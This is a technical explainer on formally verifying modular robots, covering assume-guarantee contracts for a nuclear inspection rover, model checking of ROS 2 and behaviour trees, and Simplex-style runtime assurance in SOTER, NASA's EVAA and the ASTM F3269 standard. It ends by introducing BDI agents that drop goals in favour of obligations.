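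None of these methods can determine whether a weaker requirement is acceptable. Ninety minutes of ventilation may be enough in a hospital with a backup generator but not in an ambulance far from a hospital, so the manufacturer has to find out where the ventilator will be used.

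## Contracts between modules on a nuclear inspection rover

Engineers can find some conflicts between modules before a robot moves if they write down what each module needs from the others. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) do this for a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. They write a contract for each module, then combine the contracts using rules of logic to derive a property of the whole rover.

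The rover is a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and it drives in a 3D simulation that the researchers adapted from earlier work. It has to measure the radiation at 12 numbered waypoints. Waypoint 0 is the entrance, where decontamination takes place. If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, the rover must abandon the mission and return to the entrance.

The rover runs many ROS nodes, most of them from widely used libraries. Luckcuck and colleagues merged these by hand into three larger nodes and added a fourth for the decision-making program, which runs outside ROS:

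- Localisation estimates the rover's position from its sensors.
- Navigation drives the rover to a commanded position and reports when it is there.
- The radiation sensor takes a measurement on command and classifies it as green, orange or red.
- The agent chooses the next command, which is either to move or to inspect.

### The four contracts

Each contract has the form

A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o).

If the inputs i satisfy the assumption A, the node will eventually produce outputs o that satisfy the guarantee G. The symbol ◇ means "at some moment", as in signal temporal logic, but here it has no time limit. The assumptions and guarantees use first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects and their properties, where ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exists" and ∃! means "there exists exactly one".

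| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Localisation | None | ∃! x, y · position(x, y) |
| Navigation | ∃! x, y · position(x, y) | ∀ x, y · (command = move(x, y) ∧ position(x, y)) ⇔ at(x, y) |
| Radiation sensor | r ≥ 0 | command = inspect(i) ⇒ inspected(i), and the status is green if r < 120, orange if 120 ≤ r < 250, red if r ≥ 250 |
| Agent | status ∈ {green, orange, red} | Three rules for choosing the command |

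Localisation outputs exactly one position. Navigation requires exactly one position. It reports arrival at a point when the agent has sent the rover there and the estimated position matches that point. The sensor requires a non-negative reading. When the agent tells it to inspect a waypoint, it marks the waypoint as inspected and classifies the reading.

The agent's three guarantees are, in words:

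1. If the rover is at a waypoint it has inspected and the status is not orange or red, move to the next waypoint, or to the entrance if there is none.
2. If the rover is at a waypoint it has not inspected, inspect it.
3. If the rover inspects a waypoint and the radiation is dangerous, or if no waypoints remain, return to the entrance.

The third guarantee classifies orange as dangerous, so a reading of 130 at waypoint 3 ends the mission. This conflicts with the researchers' first requirement, that the rover should keep inspecting unless the level is red, although leaving early is probably safer.

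### Rules for combining contracts

The simplest rule covers nodes in a line. Suppose node 1 sends its output to node 2, both nodes meet their contracts, and G₁ ⇒ A₂, so node 1's guarantee implies node 2's assumption. Then A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂, which means that if node 1's assumption holds, node 2's guarantee will eventually hold. Localisation and navigation fit this rule because localisation's guarantee and navigation's assumption are the same formula.

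Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues introduced this rule in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020). They used it on a rover whose obstacle detector feeds a planner, which feeds an agent. Applying the rule twice shows that if the detector receives valid input, the agent eventually chooses the shortest obstacle-free path.

When one node feeds several others, its guarantee must imply each receiver's assumption. For two receivers, the conclusion is ◇G₂ ∧ ◇G₃, meaning that both guarantees eventually hold, but perhaps at different times. When several nodes feed one, their guarantees together must imply its assumption. Each output must also persist once a node has produced it, because the receiver needs all its inputs at once.

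The rover also contains a loop, since the agent sends commands to navigation and navigation reports arrivals back to the agent. Loops can lead to circular reasoning. If each of two nodes works only when the other does, both contracts can hold while neither node ever starts. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore exclude contracts that depend on each other. For loops in the data, they apply the rules for lines, branches and joins in turn, and assume that every node finishes its work and gives a correct result for each input. They leave a fuller treatment to future work. It would need a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after each pass.

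The loop does little harm in the rover because neither navigation's assumption nor the sensor's depends on the agent. Navigation's assumption concerns only the position, which comes from localisation, and the sensor's concerns only the reading, which comes from hardware.

### Deriving a property of the rover

The main derivation concerns the agent, which receives data from navigation and the radiation sensor. G_N, G_R and G_A denote the guarantees of navigation, the radiation sensor and the agent.

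1. Navigation meets its contract: (∃! x, y · position(x, y)) ⇒ ◇G_N.
2. The sensor meets its contract: r ≥ 0 ⇒ ◇G_R.
3. The agent meets its contract: status ∈ {green, orange, red} ⇒ ◇G_A.
4. The agent's inputs are the combined outputs of navigation and the sensor.
5. The two guarantees imply the agent's assumption: G_N ∧ G_R ⇒ status ∈ {green, orange, red}.
6. Therefore (∃! x, y · position(x, y)) ∧ r ≥ 0 ⇒ ◇G_A.

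If the rover has one estimated position and the radiation reading is valid (r ≥ 0), the agent will eventually issue the command that its guarantees require. Adding localisation with the rule for lines leaves only the condition on the radiation reading, because localisation guarantees one estimated position without assuming anything.

Only step 5 can fail. It holds here because the contracts declare the status as a variable with three possible values. The sensor's guarantee alone would not be enough, because it restricts the status only after a command to inspect.

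Suppose a new sensor module can also report "unknown" while its detector warms up. Its guarantee is now only that the status is green, orange, red or unknown. An unknown status satisfies this guarantee but not the agent's assumption, so step 5 is false and step 6 no longer follows. The failed derivation identifies a mismatch for an engineer to check, though it does not prove that the rover will do anything dangerous. Here the mismatch is dangerous because the agent's first guarantee applies whenever the status is neither orange nor red, so after an unknown reading the rover would drive on to the next waypoint as if the reading had been green.

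An engineer could fix this by making the sensor report red until it is ready, or by making the agent accept "unknown" and treat it as a reason to leave.

### A contract that contradicts itself

The rules compare one node's guarantee with the next node's assumption. They do not check whether a single node can meet all its own guarantees, and the rover's agent cannot. Its third guarantee in symbols is

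∀ i · (status ∈ {red, orange} ∨ ¬∃ x, y · wayP(x, y) = i + 1) ⇒ command = move(entrance),

where wayP gives the number of the waypoint at a position, and move(entrance) abbreviates a longer expression. The authors presumably intended i to be the rover's current waypoint, but nothing in the formula says so, and ∀ i covers every whole number. There is no waypoint 13, so the condition is true for i = 12 wherever the rover happens to be. Read literally, the formula requires the agent to head for the entrance all the time. The second guarantee requires it to inspect any waypoint it has not inspected. No program can do both with one command.

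The English version avoids most of this because it applies after the rover "inspects a waypoint". Adding that condition to the formula and tying i to the rover's position would remove the contradiction. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that contracts still need checking against a system's real requirements. They currently do the derivations by hand and plan to automate them with a theorem prover. A prover could also check a contract for contradictions.

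They wrote a second agent to show that one version of a node can replace another if both meet the same contract. This agent is written in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets its stated guarantees. It returns a list of commands, and its guarantees require only that the right command be somewhere in the list. With a red status at an uninspected waypoint, the list must therefore contain both "inspect" and "return to the entrance". This removes the contradiction, but the guarantees don't specify the order of the two commands. Two agents could both meet the guarantees even if one leaves at once and the other stays to take a measurement.

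### What the checks on each node found

The derivation takes for granted that each node meets its contract. Luckcuck and colleagues checked this with a different method for each node.

The localisation node guarantees only that it reports one position at a time. A code review confirmed this, because the node's message format can carry only one position. Testing would have provided little evidence because the simulated sensors have no noise. The guarantee is very weak, since a node that always reported the same wrong position would satisfy it.

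The researchers tested navigation by sending the simulated rover to 47 random locations. It stopped 21.4 cm from the target on average, 8 cm at best and 43 cm at worst. They concluded that the node meets its contract, although the worst run far exceeded their tolerance of 25 cm. They also report a standard deviation of 4 mm, which is impossible because the best and worst runs alone would make it at least 3.7 cm. They may have meant 4 cm, in which case other runs could also have exceeded the tolerance.

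The paper models the radiation sensor's node as a short program and uses Hoare logic to prove by hand that the program classifies every reading correctly. A proof in Hoare logic shows that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. The full proofs in the appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20 instead of the contract's 120 and 250. The reasoning works for either pair, but the slip shows how easily a proof and a contract can become inconsistent when people copy between them by hand.

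The agent, a BDI program that chooses plans from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, received the most thorough check. A model checker called AJPF examined the program itself rather than a separate model. One property was that the agent eventually inspects each waypoint it reaches if it has no belief about danger. The inspect action does not carry a waypoint number, so an agent could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers therefore also checked that the agent comes to believe it has inspected each waypoint. In the published program, however, the agent adds this belief immediately after the inspect action, without checking that a reading has arrived, so the result shows that the agent's records are complete but not that it obtained every measurement.

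The model-checked properties also differ from the contract. The inspection property excludes cases with dangerous radiation, but the contract's second guarantee does not, which is why the agent could pass model checking even though its contract contradicts itself.

Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the contracts and these checks is informal. They argue that no one method suits every node, and that the engineer checking a node is best placed to choose one. Cardoso and colleagues had earlier argued that using several methods on each node gives more confidence than a proof alone, because a formal proof usually covers a simplified version of a system, whereas tests run on the real code. That is a good reason to combine methods, but each of the rover's nodes was checked with only one.

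### From contracts to monitors

The researchers write each contract in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), a text format. An RCL file lists a node's inputs and outputs, its assumptions and guarantees, and the ROS topic that carries each value. Their tool, VANDA, translates the guarantees into formulas that a monitor can check against the robot's messages.

Take the agent's second guarantee: if the rover is at waypoint i and has not inspected it, the command is inspect(i). "If a then b" is the same as "not a, or b", so VANDA produces

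(¬at(x, y) ∨ ¬wayP(x, y, i) ∨ inspected(i) ∨ command(inspect, i))*.

The star means that the formula must hold repeatedly for as long as the rover runs. An existing framework called ROSMonitoring turns the formula into a ROS node that subscribes to the relevant topics, tests each message and publishes an error if the formula is false. The researchers also had to make the agent publish some of its internal beliefs, such as which waypoint it was at, because a monitor can check only what appears on a topic.

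The translations printed in the paper leave out parts of the other two guarantees. The monitor for the first of these allows the rover to move only to the next waypoint, not to return to the entrance after the last one, so it could raise a false alarm at the end of a successful mission. The researchers' timing runs would not have exposed this, because the rover met dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and turned back.

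The researchers measured the overhead of monitoring by comparing the rover's travel time with and without monitors. Averaged over 30 runs, the difference was negligible. Monitors that only observe add little overhead, but a tool that enforces requirements has to handle messages before they take effect. Luckcuck and colleagues cite one such tool, RoboSC, which lengthens each control cycle by about 957%, an increase of only 33.5 microseconds.

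VANDA does not translate assumptions. The researchers left them out to save computing time, arguing that the derivation already shows that each node's assumption follows from its neighbours' guarantees. This argument holds between software nodes but not at the edge of the system, where no node guarantees that a Geiger counter will not return −1. The researchers acknowledge that monitors for such assumptions would help to distinguish a faulty module from an unexpected environment.

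The RCL monitors also cover only topics, but many ROS nodes communicate through services (a request and a reply) or actions (long tasks that report progress). *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) added support for services, and *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) deals with monitoring and enforcement for ROS 2 actions.

Like all monitors, these detect a breach only when it happens, so another part of the system, such as a simpler controller that engineers trust, has to turn the rover around.

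### What the contracts leave out

The derived property concerns the agent's commands, which can be correct even if the inspection is never completed. Navigation's contract requires it to report an arrival but does not require that the rover ever arrive. If a fallen drum blocked the aisle, the rover could stand still forever without violating any contract. In the published program, the agent responds to a failed move by printing "Failure". The contracts therefore do not imply the requirement that the rover eventually inspects every waypoint or ends its mission because of radiation.

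"Eventually" (◇) also sets no deadline, so an agent could wait an hour after a red reading before turning back and still satisfy its contract. The researchers chose ◇ because they had no precise timing requirements. They suggest that engineers replace it with real time limits later in development, a step that is essential for a robot in a radiation field.

Physical interactions are left out unless someone writes them into a contract. The simulation has no battery, so no contract includes one. The sensor's guarantee applies only when the agent orders an inspection, so it does not cover high radiation in the aisle between two waypoints.

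Deriving properties instead of choosing them first can miss an important one, as happened with another rover. Some of the same researchers had previously started from the requirement that this rover must never run out of battery, and showed that its modules' contracts imply it. When they applied the new rules to the same modules, they could derive only that the rover recharges fully when required. They argue that their method needs no requirement in advance and so may reveal properties that nobody expected. That could be useful when modules come from different developers, but an engineer who already knows of a hazard needs a proof that addresses it.

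Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems to see how widely the method applies, and judged that it would suit 20 of them. Another 20 concerned swarms or other systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the rules cannot handle. The researchers have not yet tried the method on a larger robot.

### Model checking ROS 2

All these rules treat one node's output as the next node's input, which assumes that messages arrive. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (2024) tested this assumption on a model with two publishers and two subscribers, using UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. The model violated two properties, that a message is never lost and that the second subscriber eventually receives a value from the first publisher. Whether a real robot loses messages depends on its queue sizes and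 timing, so an engineer who relies on a guarantee that something eventually happens should check both.

Building such models by hand is slow. *A model-based approach to automation of formal verification of ROS 2-based systems* (Dust, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that automatically fills in UPPAAL templates with timings recorded from a running robot. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), earlier templates by Dust and colleagues check how long a node takes to respond and whether its message buffer overflows. These checks complement contracts because a node can meet every guarantee about its output and still respond too late.

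### Model checking behaviour trees

Many robots use a behaviour tree to decide which skill runs when. The program goes through the tree from the top at regular intervals, called ticks. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a "selector" tries them in order until one succeeds.

In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) translate a behaviour tree, the ROS 2 nodes it calls and a model of the surroundings into one combined model. They tried this on an assembly robot that moves blocks. If a block fell from the gripper, the robot was supposed to start a recovery skill within a set time. The model checker found that the robot met this requirement with a probability of only 0.499, because the tree checked for a fallen block before the move but not during it, and in the model the block fell half the time. Replacing the sequence with a "reactive sequence", which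 keeps checking during the move, raised the probability to 1. Each model-checking run took less than a second.

Contracts describe this kind of fault well. The moving skill required the block to stay in the gripper throughout the move, but the preceding check established only that the block was there at the start.

AS2FM relies on statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs instead of searching every state. Henkel and colleagues asked for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, so an estimated probability of 1 still allows a failure rate of up to one in a hundred. These settings require about 18,400 runs under a standard bound. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about an 83% chance of not appearing in any of them.

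In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) search every state of a model of the robot's behavior tree. To keep the search manageable, they compress each tick, or pass through the tree, into a single step. In their small drone example, two ticks take 15 steps if the model follows the tree node by node, but two steps after compression. They report comparisons on trees of up to 2,055 nodes, and they found a previously unreported violation of battery priority in a drone tree recreated from another tool's example. The compression assumes that the surroundings change only between ticks. If a block falls halfway through a tick, the change appears in the model at the next one, which is harmless when ticks are short and the robot can wait that long.

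Henkel and colleagues compared AS2FM with an earlier version of BehaVerify on a robot moving around a grid. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to about 110 squares wide, but its running time grew exponentially with grid width, while AS2FM's grew linearly. The comparison used only one example, and the tools use different methods, since AS2FM samples possible runs and BehaVerify checks them exhaustively. An engineer might use sampling to find common faults in the whole robot, then search the behavior tree exhaustively for rare ones.

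### Skills that predict their own effects

Contracts are easiest to write for modules whose behaviour engineers already understand. Tools can check the contracts of hand-written skills before the robot runs. *Robotics software engineering* (Malavolta, Ciccozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, EzSkiROS, which detects contract violations when a developer combines skills. A skill learned from demonstrations has no such contract, because nobody wrote down when it works or what it achieves.

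In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) trains skills that output a prediction along with their movements. For example, a skill generating the motion for picking up a book might also predict that the robot will be holding the book and that the book will no longer be on the table. A planner can use such predictions to choose the next skill, monitor progress and replan when a step fails. Quartey evaluated the skills on the RoboMimic set of manipulation tasks and on a task called PushBarrier, which included recombining skills and recovering from adversarial disturbances.

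The predictions resemble guarantees, and a planner can chain them in a similar way, but engineers can try to prove a contract's guarantees. A learned prediction can be wrong, and because the same model produces the movement and the prediction, one misperception can make both wrong. If the model mistakes a box for the book, it may grasp the box and predict that the robot is holding the book. A separate check, such as a camera that identifies the object in the gripper, would be more likely to catch the error.

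## Untrusted controllers with verified fallbacks on drones and aircraft

Engineers who cannot write a dependable contract for a learned controller can still limit when it controls the robot. The Simplex architecture does this with three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simpler verified one (the safe controller), and a decision module that switches between them. The unverified controller runs most of the time, and the safe controller takes over when the robot gets close to danger.

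According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, control engineers introduced the Simplex architecture in 1998, and Lui Sha summed it up in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says it was first meant for testing new controllers on dangerous machines and updating control software while a machine was running. Much recent work uses it to contain machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting the learned controller's authority, because verifying the controller itself is often infeasible.

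### Switching in time

The decision module checks the robot's state at a fixed interval, Δ. It may leave the unverified controller in charge only if the safe controller could take over in any state the robot might reach before the next check and still keep the robot safe.

Suppose a warehouse cart drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 m/s, and the safe controller brakes at 2.5 m/s². Braking takes 2²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.8 m. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the cart can travel another 0.2 m before the next check. The unverified controller can therefore keep control only if the wall is at least 1.0 m away. For speed v, deceleration a and distance d, the condition is

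d ≥ vΔ + v²/(2a).

This formula assumes the cart does not speed up, which is guaranteed only at top speed. Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s², and the decision module checks every half second. By the next check, the unverified controller could have brought the cart to 2 m/s over 0.75 m, and the cart would then need another 0.8 m to stop. The safe distance is therefore 1.55 m, but the formula gives 0.7 m. To be safe, the decision module has to calculate the distance using the worst command the unverified controller could send.

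The check also has to allow for a delay after the switch, because the safe controller runs on its own schedule and may not send its first command for up to another check interval, Δ. Looking two intervals ahead raises the distance at top speed to 1.2 m with checks every 0.1 seconds and 2.8 m with checks every 0.5 seconds. In a small room, the slower checks would leave the unverified controller little space to drive fast.

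### Switching and shielding

A shield changes individual commands but leaves the same controller in charge. Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s, 40 cm from the wall, and the unverified controller commands 2 m/s. With checks every 0.1 seconds and the same two-interval allowance, a shield could reduce the command to 1 m/s, the highest speed from which the cart can still stop, and leave the steering unchanged. A Simplex decision module would instead give the safe controller full control until the cart was well clear of the wall.

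The shield interferes less, so the cart may still finish its task on time. But the shield can block so many commands that the robot does nothing useful, and its corrections can switch on and off rapidly (chattering). *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives chattering as one reason to prefer Simplex on robots with small computers. Another reason it gives is that some alternatives calculate all the reachable states while the robot is moving, and may finish too late.

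Simplex can also chatter, switching rapidly back and forth between controllers. If the decision module returned control as soon as the cart was 1.2 m from the wall, the unverified controller could immediately drive it back toward the wall. The decision module therefore has to return control at a greater distance from the wall than the distance at which it takes control away.

Engineers call both approaches runtime assurance, and a robot can use them together.

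### SOTER's conditions

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built Simplex into a programming language for robots. The programmer supplies an unverified and a safe controller, chooses Δ, and writes two tests, one for taking control from the unverified controller and one for returning it. The compiler generates the decision module and produces code that runs on ROS. In one of the paper's examples, the unverified controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the safe controller every 60 and the decision module every 150.

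The language distinguishes a safe set of states, which the robot must never leave, from a smaller "safer" set inside it, where the unverified controller can regain control. A protected module is well-formed if it meets five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| P1a | Both controllers run at least once every Δ |
| P1b | Both controllers publish on the same topics |
| P2a | From any state in the safe set, the safe controller keeps the robot in that set forever |
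| P2b | From any state in the safe set, the safe controller eventually brings the robot into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ |
| P3 | From any state in the safer set, no sequence of commands can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ |

Desai and colleagues prove that a well-formed module never leaves the safe set if it starts there with the safe controller in charge. While the safe controller is in charge, the robot stays safe by P2a. When the unverified controller takes over, P3 guarantees that nothing it does can take the robot out of the safe set for 2Δ, and the next check comes after Δ. If that check finds that the robot could leave the safe set within the next 2Δ, the decision module switches back to the safe controller. The robot is still guaranteed to stay in the safe set for another Δ, because the previous check covered 2Δ, and by P1a the safe controller will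 run within that time.

The proof does not need P2b, which is meant to ensure that the unverified controller gets control back. It depends on the range of commands the unverified controller can send, not on its code, so a developer can install a new version that stays within that range without repeating the proof.

Most of the difficulty is in P2a, and the paper's own battery module shows how easily a definition can violate it. The paper defines the safe set for the battery as any charge above zero. A drone high in the air with 0.1% charge is in that set, but it may not have enough charge to land, so P2a fails as written. The module's switching test avoids the problem by keeping a reserve. It lands the drone when

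b − c < T,

where b is the charge, c is the most the drone could use in 2Δ, and T is the charge needed to land from its maximum height. If T is 10% and c is 2%, the drone lands once its charge falls below 12%. A correct safe set would exclude any flying drone with less than T.

The compiler checks that modules are well-formed, but Desai and colleagues treat the method for checking P2 and P3 as beyond the paper's scope. For the drone, they used existing tools from control theory, one of which also generated the safe controller that avoids obstacles.

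### Composing protected modules

The paper's surveillance drone has three protected modules. One plans routes around obstacles, one lands the drone before its battery runs out, and one keeps the drone close to its route. Desai and colleagues prove that the guarantees of well-formed modules all hold together if no two of them share a node or publish on the same topic. Each module's proof allows for any behaviour by the rest of the system, so adding another module cannot invalidate it.

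The drone satisfies the rule about topics because its modules form a chain. The battery module receives a route and either passes it on or replaces it with a landing route. The last module follows whichever route it receives, so the drone still avoids obstacles as it lands.

The cleaning robot's path follower and obstacle avoider cannot be two separate protected modules, because both publish wheel commands. An engineer could instead combine them in one module, with the path follower as the unverified controller and the avoider, once verified, as the safe one. The robot would then never hit the chair leg. But P2b requires the avoider to give control back, so the robot could still shuttle between the two without finishing the floor, as it did with the multiplexer. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this problem in self-driving cars by checking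 whether a command leaves the car able to complete its mission, for example to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

Composition is also harder when one module's guarantee depends on another's behaviour. The battery reserve is enough only if the drone lands roughly as planned. If the last module's safe controller takes a slow detour around a building, landing uses more charge. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that when one module switches to its safe controller, another may have to switch with it, and they leave this coordination to future work.

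### 104 hours of simulated flight

Desai and colleagues first flew a drone around four waypoints with the PX4 autopilot's standard controllers and no protection. The drone overshot its turns at high speed, and some of its paths hit obstacles. The trip from the first waypoint to the last averaged 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, so SOTER kept most of the speed advantage. The researchers also put bugs into the route planner so that some routes crossed obstacles, and added a protected module to catch them.

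They then simulated the complete drone for 104 hours, in which it flew about 1,500 km between random points. The unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. A safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

In all 34 crashes, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the operating system did not run it in time. The crashes are consistent with the proof because the simulation computer did not meet condition P1a. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is built to meet deadlines, would prevent these crashes, but they did not test one. If the 109 successful takeovers do not include the crashes, about a quarter of the dangerous situations ended in a crash.

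The setting was also easy because the obstacles were stationary and known in advance, and there was no wind. The proof assumes accurate position estimates. The researchers also flew SOTER's code on a real drone but report no count of takeovers or crashes from those flights.

### When safety functions conflict

In *SOTER on ROS*, a later version, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) gave each of two small wheeled robots three safety functions that could all take over the same plan. One sends the robot to its charger when the battery is low, one keeps it inside a boundary, and one makes it wait if the other robot is heading for the same place. When several detect danger at once, the software follows a fixed order that the researchers chose by hand: collisions, then the boundary, then the battery. This order suits wheeled robots, which stop when the battery is empty, but a drone that waited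 for another until its battery ran out would fall.

NASA designed its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) for conflicts of this kind. It grew out of a system for F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot at the last moment to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the unverified controller. NASA credits the F-16 system with saving 11 pilots.

EVAA has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace limits and other hazards. Hook and Skoog argue in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one complex monitor. However, two monitors can request incompatible manoeuvres. For example, if a drone is flying along the edge of a no-fly zone towards a tower, the terrain monitor might request a turn into the zone while the airspace monitor requests a turn away from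 it.

Each monitor sends its requested manoeuvre and the consequence of not acting to a central program called the Moral Compass, which gives control to the monitor reporting the most serious consequence. The drone's autopilot then carries out that monitor's manoeuvre. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, EVAA prioritises people over property and property over the mission. It can therefore let an unpiloted drone crash to avoid hitting a piloted aircraft.

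The consequence of a hazard can depend on where the aircraft is flying. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog lists the consequence of an air collision as loss of life and that of a ground collision as loss of property. That is reasonable for a drone over empty desert, but a ground collision on a crowded beach could also kill people.

Choosing the most serious request can also be wasteful if another manoeuvre would satisfy both monitors. In NASA's diagram of EVAA's second version, the program also receives a list of non-viable manoeuvres, which could help it avoid the most serious hazard without flying into the next one.

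### Evidence from flights

NASA began flying EVAA's first version in May 2017. In one test, which involved a no-fly zone and a 600-foot (183 m) obstacle, control passed between the route follower, the airspace monitor and the terrain monitor. Skoog presents the test as successfully resolving conflicts between monitors but doesn't give the number of runs or failures.

The COVID-19 pandemic prevented the team from completing flight tests of the second version, so they tested it in simulators. NASA reports that it avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then under consideration for small drones, and that in rural and wilderness areas its forced-landing function was at least as safe as a human pilot who could see the drone. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, a NASA report on the project, adds that EVAA resolved priority conflicts when several hazards arose together.

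Ancel (2024) describes a larger set of NASA-linked flight experiments, over 100 in total, with software that detects and responds to hazards. In the first of them, the software calculated and recorded evasive manoeuvres, but the drone did not carry them out. This tests the decisions safely but cannot show whether the manoeuvres would have worked.

The newest flights come from Shield AI, which makes autonomy software for military aircraft. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes three tests of a multi-monitor system in 2025. In June, the terrain monitor sounded "Pull Up" alerts aboard a Cessna 170 for simulated terrain. In August, it took over from Shield AI's autonomy software on a remote-controlled aircraft heading for a simulated hill. In November, the company combined it with a monitor for air traffic, and the test aircraft avoided both terrain in its way and an aircraft on its right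 by turning left and climbing.

The November test is the most relevant, because a rule that considered only one hazard could have chosen a manoeuvre that led into the other. But the account comes from the company itself and does not report failures or false alarms. The work is also not independent of NASA's, since Mark Skoog, who led EVAA, leads the company's partner on the project.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

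Aviation authorities normally approve software by examining how its developers specified, wrote and tested it. A neural network or an off-the-shelf autopilot often cannot pass this examination. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the standards organisation ASTM, describes how a developer can use runtime assurance instead. ASTM lists this second edition as active. EVAA influenced both editions.

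The standard requires the designer to calculate where the protection works:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each R is the set of conditions in which one fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. The aircraft may use the system only where at least one fallback and at least one monitor work. For example, if a terrain monitor works only over mapped ground and no other monitor works elsewhere, the drone must stay within the mapped area.

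The designer must also account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery. This covers the kind of late response that caused SOTER's 34 crashes. Like SOTER, the standard allows several protected systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to produce the same output. Competing monitors belong inside one system, where an arbitrator selects exactly one fallback. The designer must provide a priority scheme. The standard does not prescribe one, but it suggests choosing the fallback with the lowest-risk outcome. EVAA prioritizes the hazard with the highest consequence, which can lead to a different choice.

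### Dependence on the decision module and the ranking

One objection to these designs is that safety depends on the decision module and, where monitors compete, on their ranking. If the decision module overestimates the distance to the wall, the cart can hit the wall even if both of its controllers work correctly.

Supporters reply that these parts are small enough to verify. The cart's decision module evaluates one inequality, whereas a learned controller may have millions of parameters. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition of F3269, add that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the same level of assurance that the unverified function would otherwise have needed. For example, if a faulty autopilot could destroy the aircraft, all three have to meet the strictest requirements.

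This deals well with programming errors in the decision module, but it does not cover what the module depends on. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that separating the controllers does not make them independent. They may share sensors, power, processors or memory, and the developer still has to show that the module detects danger early enough and that the fallback works. F3269 requires checks on incoming data, such as whether a compass reading is between 0 and 360 degrees and whether different measurements agree. EVAA adds a second switch for emergencies in which its data become unreliable. Such checks can miss an error that affects all the sensors in the same way.

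*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex architecture to perception, where a learned module and a safer one interpret sensor data together. This cooperation may help the vehicle detect more, but it can also let errors in the learned module reach the safer one, so developers need to examine every exchange between them.

The ranking is harder to defend by proof, because a program can apply it perfectly and still sacrifice the wrong thing. Skoog's approach is to write the rules down in advance, build a working example and submit the results to the US Federal Aviation Administration and others for review. Hazard analysis can help reviewers find cases that the rules don't cover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies it to a neural-network wingman with collision avoidance and airspace limits, and examines the interactions between the ground station, the piloted lead aircraft,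 the wingman and its internal parts.

Ranking people, property and mission by priority doesn't resolve every conflict. If a drone can avoid a piloted aircraft only by diving towards a hiker, either choice puts a life at risk. The software then has to compare how likely each collision is and how many people it could kill, which takes more data and more complex code than a ranking. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to choose between competing monitors and fallbacks.

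## Agents that drop goals which conflict with obligations

The program that chooses a robot's goals can resolve some conflicts before the robot gets close to danger, which is when a fallback controller takes over. If the program ranks a duty above the current task, it can drop the task, carry out the duty and perhaps return to the task later.

Suppose a care robot is carrying medicine to the living room of a residential home. The delivery will take another two minutes and is due in ten. The robot must not enter the bedroom, and if a resident falls, it must raise the alarm within 30 seconds by pressing a button on the wall. A resident falls while the robot is 20 seconds away from the nearest button, which is in the corridor.

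The delivery and the alarm conflict because both need the robot's wheels, so the robot has to interrupt the delivery to raise the alarm. If it could raise the alarm by radio, it would keep driving.

### The decision cycle of a BDI agent

The agent on the nuclear inspection rover was a BDI program, named after its beliefs, desires and intentions. The model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human action, which Rao and Georgeff adapted for software. As Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021) describe it in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, the agent repeats four steps:

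1. It revises its beliefs using new sensor readings. The care robot now believes that a resident has fallen.
2. It generates desires, the things it could try to achieve given its beliefs and current intentions.
3. It filters the desires and commits to some of them, which become intentions.
4. It selects the next action that serves its intentions.

Programmers usually write the plans in advance. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), each plan has a trigger, a list of steps, and a condition that must hold before the agent adopts the plan. A fall could trigger the plan "drive to the corridor button, press it" if the corridor is clear.

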